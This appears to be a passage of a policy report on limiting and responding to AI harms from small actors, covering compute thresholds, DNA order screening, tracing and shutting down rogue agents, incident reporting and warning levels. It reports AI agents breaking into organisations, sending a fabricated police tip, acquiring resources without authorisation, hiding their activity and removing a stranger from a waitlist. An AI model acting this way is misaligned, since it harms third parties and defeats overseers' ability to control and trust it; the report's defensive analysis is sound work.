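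The rates are very uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so a tenfold fall could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The sixfold rate is slightly outside that range, although progress may have sped up since. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and nobody has measured a comparable rate for hacking or for running a chemical plant. Some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a small developer might benefit less, although distillation may make up for some of the difference.

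Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but at a threefold rate they would have to cut it by two thirds every year, and it would soon cover universities and small start-ups. The leading companies' training runs keep growing, so even an unchanged threshold covers more models each year. Compute is probably still a good first filter, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger by itself, so a law that relies on it should let officials add a smaller model when tests show that it is dangerous.

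### Screening of DNA orders

Access to biological materials can also be controlled through the companies that make custom DNA. Laboratories often order it by sending these companies a sequence. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that companies that screen orders compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer is suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order. Many of the major companies do this voluntarily.

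On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders compulsory for part of the market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Recipients of federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software by trying to defeat it. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

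It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine may run only jobs authorised by approved screening software. Machines already in laboratories remain a gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal money, so it misses many of the small actors this report is concerned with. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who called for compulsory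 screening in an open letter in June 2026.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 quotes, welcomes the policy but thinks that some of its key terms are vague and that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy applies only in the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk. If 95% of companies screened their orders, they would stop 95% of dangerous buyers who chose a company at random, but not a buyer who looked for a company that doesn't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

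Screening protects better against a deliberate attack with a known pathogen than against ecological damage. A plant that chokes a lake is not a pathogen or a toxin, and neither the pond-supply shop's agent nor the farmers in Otago ordered any DNA. Border inspections and rules on the trade in live plants are more useful against such accidents.

### Costs and the defenders' replies

All of these checks require collecting information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. A cloud company has to examine its customers' owners, and a DNA company has to keep a record for eight years of what a biologist ordered. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks can protect privacy and need not enable government surveillance. This is a good argument for location checks, since a data centre's address reveals little about its customers,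 but it is less reassuring for a processor that can report on a computation or block it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc of countries might use deliberate flaws in such a processor to restrict another bloc's chips.

Identity checks can also hurt honest customers when a company isn't ready to run them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government later lifted the restriction. A small firm that had built its business on one of those models would have had no time to prepare.

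DNA screening creates more routine work. If a company wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless orders, its staff would have to examine 10,000 orders while the customers waited. Esvelt expects a large burden on institutions' biosafety officers, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for its part. A large university can hire another officer more easily than a start-up can. Defenders of screening point out that responsible companies already pay for screening and compete with others that don't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, which may be why major American synthesis companies support one.

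Controls can also concentrate power. The November chip rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new licensing requirement in the five added countries if exporters file reports, which gives American data-centre companies an advantage over local ones. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks of DNA screening. Supporters of location checks argue that better tracking would let the United States sell chips to more countries, because officials would not have to block a whole country to stop a few smugglers.

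The legal thresholds are easier to defend against this objection than strict limits on chips, because the full legal duties fall on the richest developers. A university that wanted to check a leading laboratory's safety claims would need a good deal of computing power itself, and it would have less money and fewer lawyers than the laboratory to help it get that power.

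## Containing an uncontrolled system and preparing for wider access

Limits on models, chips and DNA orders would not have stopped the two dairy contractors, so somebody would still have had to find their agent and shut it down. This took the contractors four days, even though they knew the agent existed, had its log and wanted it to stop. When an operator is anonymous or has lost interest, other people have to do this, and they start with much less information.

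### Noticing the problem

If an operator isn't watching for a loss of control, the people or businesses the system harms are left to discover it. They might include a hosting company with an unpaid bill, a business that detects an intruder in its network, or an angler who finds dead fish.

Organisations with security staff can be slow too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over four and a half days. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, and the earliest run involved was from April, three months earlier. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script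 for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

The security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents, 59 of them between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure as 70 days. That figure overstates detection time because it includes any time a company spent investigating or keeping quiet. But the ledger leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

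Monitoring the water is the quickest way to detect harm to a river. An oxygen probe below the outfall can raise an alarm within minutes, and it works equally well whether the cause is an AI agent, a power cut or a technician's mistake. Responders can therefore start protecting the river before anyone knows that software is to blame.

### Tracing the system and cutting it off

People at the site can act fastest. If someone is there and the equipment has manual controls, they can take over from the agent in minutes without knowing who runs it or where. They should do this before anyone shuts down the agent's server, because otherwise the blowers may stay at their last setting with nothing controlling them. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's counterpart to the British institute, warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. At a wastewater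 plant, switching everything off would cause the pollution the responders wanted to prevent.

Tracing the agent takes longer. The plant's controller may have recorded the network address that sent the commands, which can identify the hosting company that holds the customer's name and payment details. A cooperative host in the same country can supply these in hours. A foreign host may insist on a formal legal request, and a review for President Obama in 2013 found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Police in many countries can ask one another to preserve records much sooner, but this doesn't stop the pump. Hosts can also close an account for breaking their terms, so calling the host with good evidence will often achieve more than a warrant.

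If the agent is running on a stolen account, the name on the account is that of another victim. Even identifying the agent's real owner may not help much, because the owner may no longer have a working password. A draft American plan from CISA (2024), the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, divides the response to a major cyber incident into four lines of effort: helping victims secure their systems, pursuing whoever is responsible, gathering intelligence, and the victims' own response. Only the pursuit depends on there being a culprit to find, so the other three can go ahead without an operator.

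The host, the bank and the provider of a closed model can cut the agent off, but if it runs an open-weight model on a private machine, someone has to get to that machine to stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop where NIST, the American standards institute, consulted more than 400 people. Participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that works through many connected services. Responders also have to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and a careless operator is unlikely to have the list they need to do so.

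Copies make containment harder because those still running can reinfect machines that responders have cleaned, so removal has to happen nearly everywhere at once. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, remotely deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers without their owners' help. Operations like that take preparation. Participants in the same workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

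### Repair and clean-up

After the agent stops, its victims have to close the routes it used. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include cancelling every credential the agent reached, rebuilding damaged systems from verified copies, and removing any hidden way for the agent to get back in. Before restarting, an operator should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

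The model's own behaviour is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue". A developer can train a better version, but someone else may keep running the old one.

The agencies wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* shows. A TechRadar writer complains that this leaves out the victims, none of whom, he says, was training or testing such an agent when an incident reached them. He sells security services to companies like the victims, but his complaint is fair, especially for small sites, which have few people to carry out ten practices of any kind.

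Physical clean-up follows a much older routine. In the United States, the Coast Guard leads the federal response to spills of oil and hazardous substances on the coast, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads it inland. They can begin within hours, before anyone knows who caused the spill, and use public funds while officials look for someone to charge. Responders can also add oxygen to water that has too little. Thames Water has kept two vessels on the tidal Thames that can each add about 30 tonnes of oxygen a day after storms wash sewage into the river. A stream below a dairy has no such vessel, and a portable aerator protects only one pool.

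The public doesn't always have to pay for the damage when an AI's operator can't be found. Under the American Clean Water Act, the holder of a discharge permit is responsible for what the site discharges, whether a person or an AI adjusted the equipment. Responsibility is harder to assign when the damage doesn't come from a particular site, as when an invasive plant arrives in a thousand separate parcels.

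### Reporting rules

Responders would work faster if they knew what had happened in earlier incidents. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents it as a draft for public comment.

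Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would report any case in which an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses, and keep the agent's instructions, actions and credentials as evidence. Members would have to report an incident even if the operator had believed the system was in a simulation.

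Under the draft, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours if they are customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. This would be a large improvement on a median of 70 days to disclosure.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Pilots have a strong reason to use that system, because someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. SAFE offers its members no legal protection, and governments would take part only as observers. Its backers are relying on the existing habit of sharing information in cybersecurity. That may be enough for near misses, but it seems optimistic to rely on it for an incident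 that could end in a lawsuit.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international record of AI incidents, since the developer, tester, cloud company and user may be in four different countries. For small actors, the best hope is that hosts and victims will report incidents, because an operator like MJ Rathbun's would be unlikely to join an industry alliance.

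Neither SAFE nor the October practices fit the dairy accident well. The dairies had authorised the contractors' agent, and the accident killed fish rather than exposing confidential information. National Law Review reports that the October practices do cover unauthorised use of physical equipment. But they define an incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises explicit or implied limits set by the operator. The contractors set almost no limits, though a lawyer could argue that they implied one against killing the river. Under such a definition, it is harder to show that an agent broke a rule the more careless its operator was.

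### Warning levels

Some researchers want warnings about the overall level of danger as well as reports on single incidents. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often people have observed these indicators.

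| Level | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
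| 5 | Controls fail fundamentally, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which published the scheme, rated that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2. The agents had reached real systems, and in every incident they had acquired resources without authorisation.

A level higher than 2 would be defensible. The institute found three indicators in AISI's most serious case, and the agent in that case also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Both are features of Level 4. Level 2 makes sense if Level 4 requires all of its features, since the incidents were not widespread and AISI found no resulting harm. The case for Level 3 has become stronger since August. A TechRadar article counts about 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which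 reached an outside party. These incidents happened during training or testing, but so did the ones that the institute had already treated as real-world incidents.

Reports of AI acting against users' instructions are rising outside the laboratories too. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded 338 in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. In one case, an Australian asked an OpenClaw agent to help them get into a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list, then apologised but could not put the customer back. Growing use of agents and growing press interest would both raise the number of reports, even if the average agent behaved no worse.

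The levels describe the behaviour of AI systems in general, so they give a local responder little guidance. If the dairy agent's rented server counts as an unauthorised resource, the accident is an isolated incident at Level 2, the same level as the gym booking. A water company needs a different scale, based on how much oxygen is left in the water and how many hours until the fish die.

### Where the danger lies

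Many AI safety researchers have seen loss of control mainly as a problem for leading laboratories. These laboratories have the strongest models, so dangerous behaviour should appear there first, in time for them to warn everyone else. Their models could also defend the rest of society against weaker systems that escaped human control.

Critics replied in 2025 that laboratories might not give the warning. Anthropic's promises to publish were among the strongest in the industry, but they covered summaries of tests on deployed models, not on models still in development. There was also no agreed standard for what counted as a serious sign. OpenAI's 2026 disclosure of an attack that involved an unreleased model partly answers this criticism, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Manifold found that only 24% of disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model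 and version, so outsiders would often struggle to learn anything useful from them.

The critics' second reply was that other companies would publish dangerous models anyway, and that one published model is enough. This looks a little less certain now that Alibaba has withheld its best model and DeepSeek has said it may do the same. Their third reply was that nobody could agree on and enforce worldwide rules within the capability lag, which is well under a year. This reply has held up best, since America, China and Europe have each produced rules or proposals since then, but none of them amounts to a worldwide limit on open weights.

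The critics also expect that somebody will try anything people can do with an agent. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent did no serious damage because the models of the time were poor at long tasks.

Buck Shlegeris disputes part of this criticism. He leads Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and considers it quite possible that some operators will take no precautions. He researches techniques for developers who want to reduce the danger, because nobody else would use them. He also thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their systems under control even while others don't, because the controlled systems could fight off attacks by uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

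Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of harm is specified. Shlegeris has the better argument about a permanent, worldwide loss of control, since a mediocre system would have to outdo every stronger one that people still directed. The dairy agent didn't have to outdo any other system to cause harm, and needed only one unguarded control panel and a few nights.

### Stronger defenders and a weak river

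AI can help with detection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and start to contain them before a human notices. Such a system could spot blowers running too slowly at night, but it would need sensors and a way to act on their readings. Letting it close valves by itself would also give that control to any intruder who took it over.

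Defenders can often recover from a digital attack by restoring a database from a backup, but a single spill can do permanent damage if it kills the last population of a snail species. Suppose that in one year 200 badly supervised agents come close to causing a serious spill, and that defences stop each one independently 99% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. To bring it below 10%, the defences would have to work 99.95% of the time.

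The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every site alike. Most spills end in water that can recover, and defenders can start with the few sites that stand above a spring with a snail species found nowhere else. The work there is mostly slow and ordinary, such as replacing a control panel, building a wall around a tank or teaching the weekend staff to turn a valve by hand. A better AI model can help plan this work but can't do the construction.

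### Using the lag to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. It proposes reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For the dairies, that could mean denying the agent access to the blowers, setting a minimum speed for them, and keeping an aerator in the shed.

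Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, develops a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues against the proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the threat is real but thinks this approach would be ineffective and oppressive.

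Toner's argument depends on the difference between following the most advanced models and denying people a fixed ability, such as the skill to hack a power grid. Governments can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing centres, because the cost of building the best model keeps rising. But the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls, which also erodes compute thresholds, so governments trying to deny it would have to watch more people every year and would succeed less often. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary field were enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls have been enormously costly even with scarce enriched uranium as a bottleneck.

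Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Governments could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying open releases for a limited time. For example, a six-month lag, six months' notice from good forecasting and a one-year delay would give defenders two years. Her own examples of preparation are about hacking and disease, and include training critical infrastructure operators, developing new defensive software and stockpiling protective equipment. She describes them as a non-expert's sketch.

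Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short, or critical infrastructure too hard to overhaul. CISA says it regularly sees a lack of basic cybersecurity practices in these systems. Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

That exclusion seems right for superintelligence but too broad for small operators' accidents. An agent that mismanages a pump is not more capable than an engineer, and engineers have plenty of experience with failing equipment. Her argument is hard to apply to the dairies because their buffer has already run out, so the preparations are overdue.

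### Water, industry and ecosystems

Small waterworks and treatment plants need a minimum setting that software can't change, an oxygen or chlorine probe with its own alarm, and someone who has practised running the plant by hand. Progress on the rules has been patchy. Since 2018, American law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans, but smaller systems are exempt. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in routine inspections, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry groups sued. In 2024 it reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected broke basic security requirements, and that some still used default passwords.

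Monitoring has improved more. In 2016, water companies in England had monitors on fewer than 1,000 storm overflows, the pipes that release sewage when sewers are full. By the end of 2023, they had monitors on all of the more than 14,000 overflows. The monitors don't measure the effect on the river, but they show when an overflow is running without anyone having to admit a mistake. Installing them took seven years, several times longer than even the generous two-year buffer.

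The European Union's rules for chemical stores apply no matter who or what runs the controls. The rules were introduced after a dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, and now cover about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Operators must have plans to prevent and respond to accidents, and inspectors generally visit the most hazardous sites every year. After the Sandoz fire, companies along the Rhine built basins to catch contaminated firefighting water, and the countries on the river improved their system for warning one another. These basins would also catch a spill caused by an AI agent. The smallest stores hold too little to be covered by the EU rules and would need simpler ones, perhaps requiring only a wall and a hand-operated valve.

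Software can also interfere with safety equipment. In 2017, malware reached the computerised safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which shut down without an accident. A mechanical relief valve cannot be attacked this way because it has no network connection. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that five governments advised operators of critical infrastructure in 2026 to introduce AI agents gradually and keep humans overseeing them. This advice is sound, but it would not have helped the contractors, who would never have read it.

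Protecting ecosystems means finding newly arrived invasive species early and keeping backup populations of species that can't be replaced. The European Union bans the import and sale of listed invasive species, and a country that detects a new one must normally start to eradicate it within three months. The list grew from 37 species in 2016 to 88 in 2022. Water hyacinth, a fast-growing floating plant, has been on it from the beginning. An AI agent trying to save money on pond supplies might still order the plant, and customs officers would have to find the parcel to stop it.

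Spare populations kept in captivity can make an otherwise permanent loss reversible. Since 2007 the Freshwater Biological Association has bred pearl mussels from several English rivers in captivity beside Windermere. If a river lost its mussels, it could be restocked from there, though the population would take decades to recover fully.
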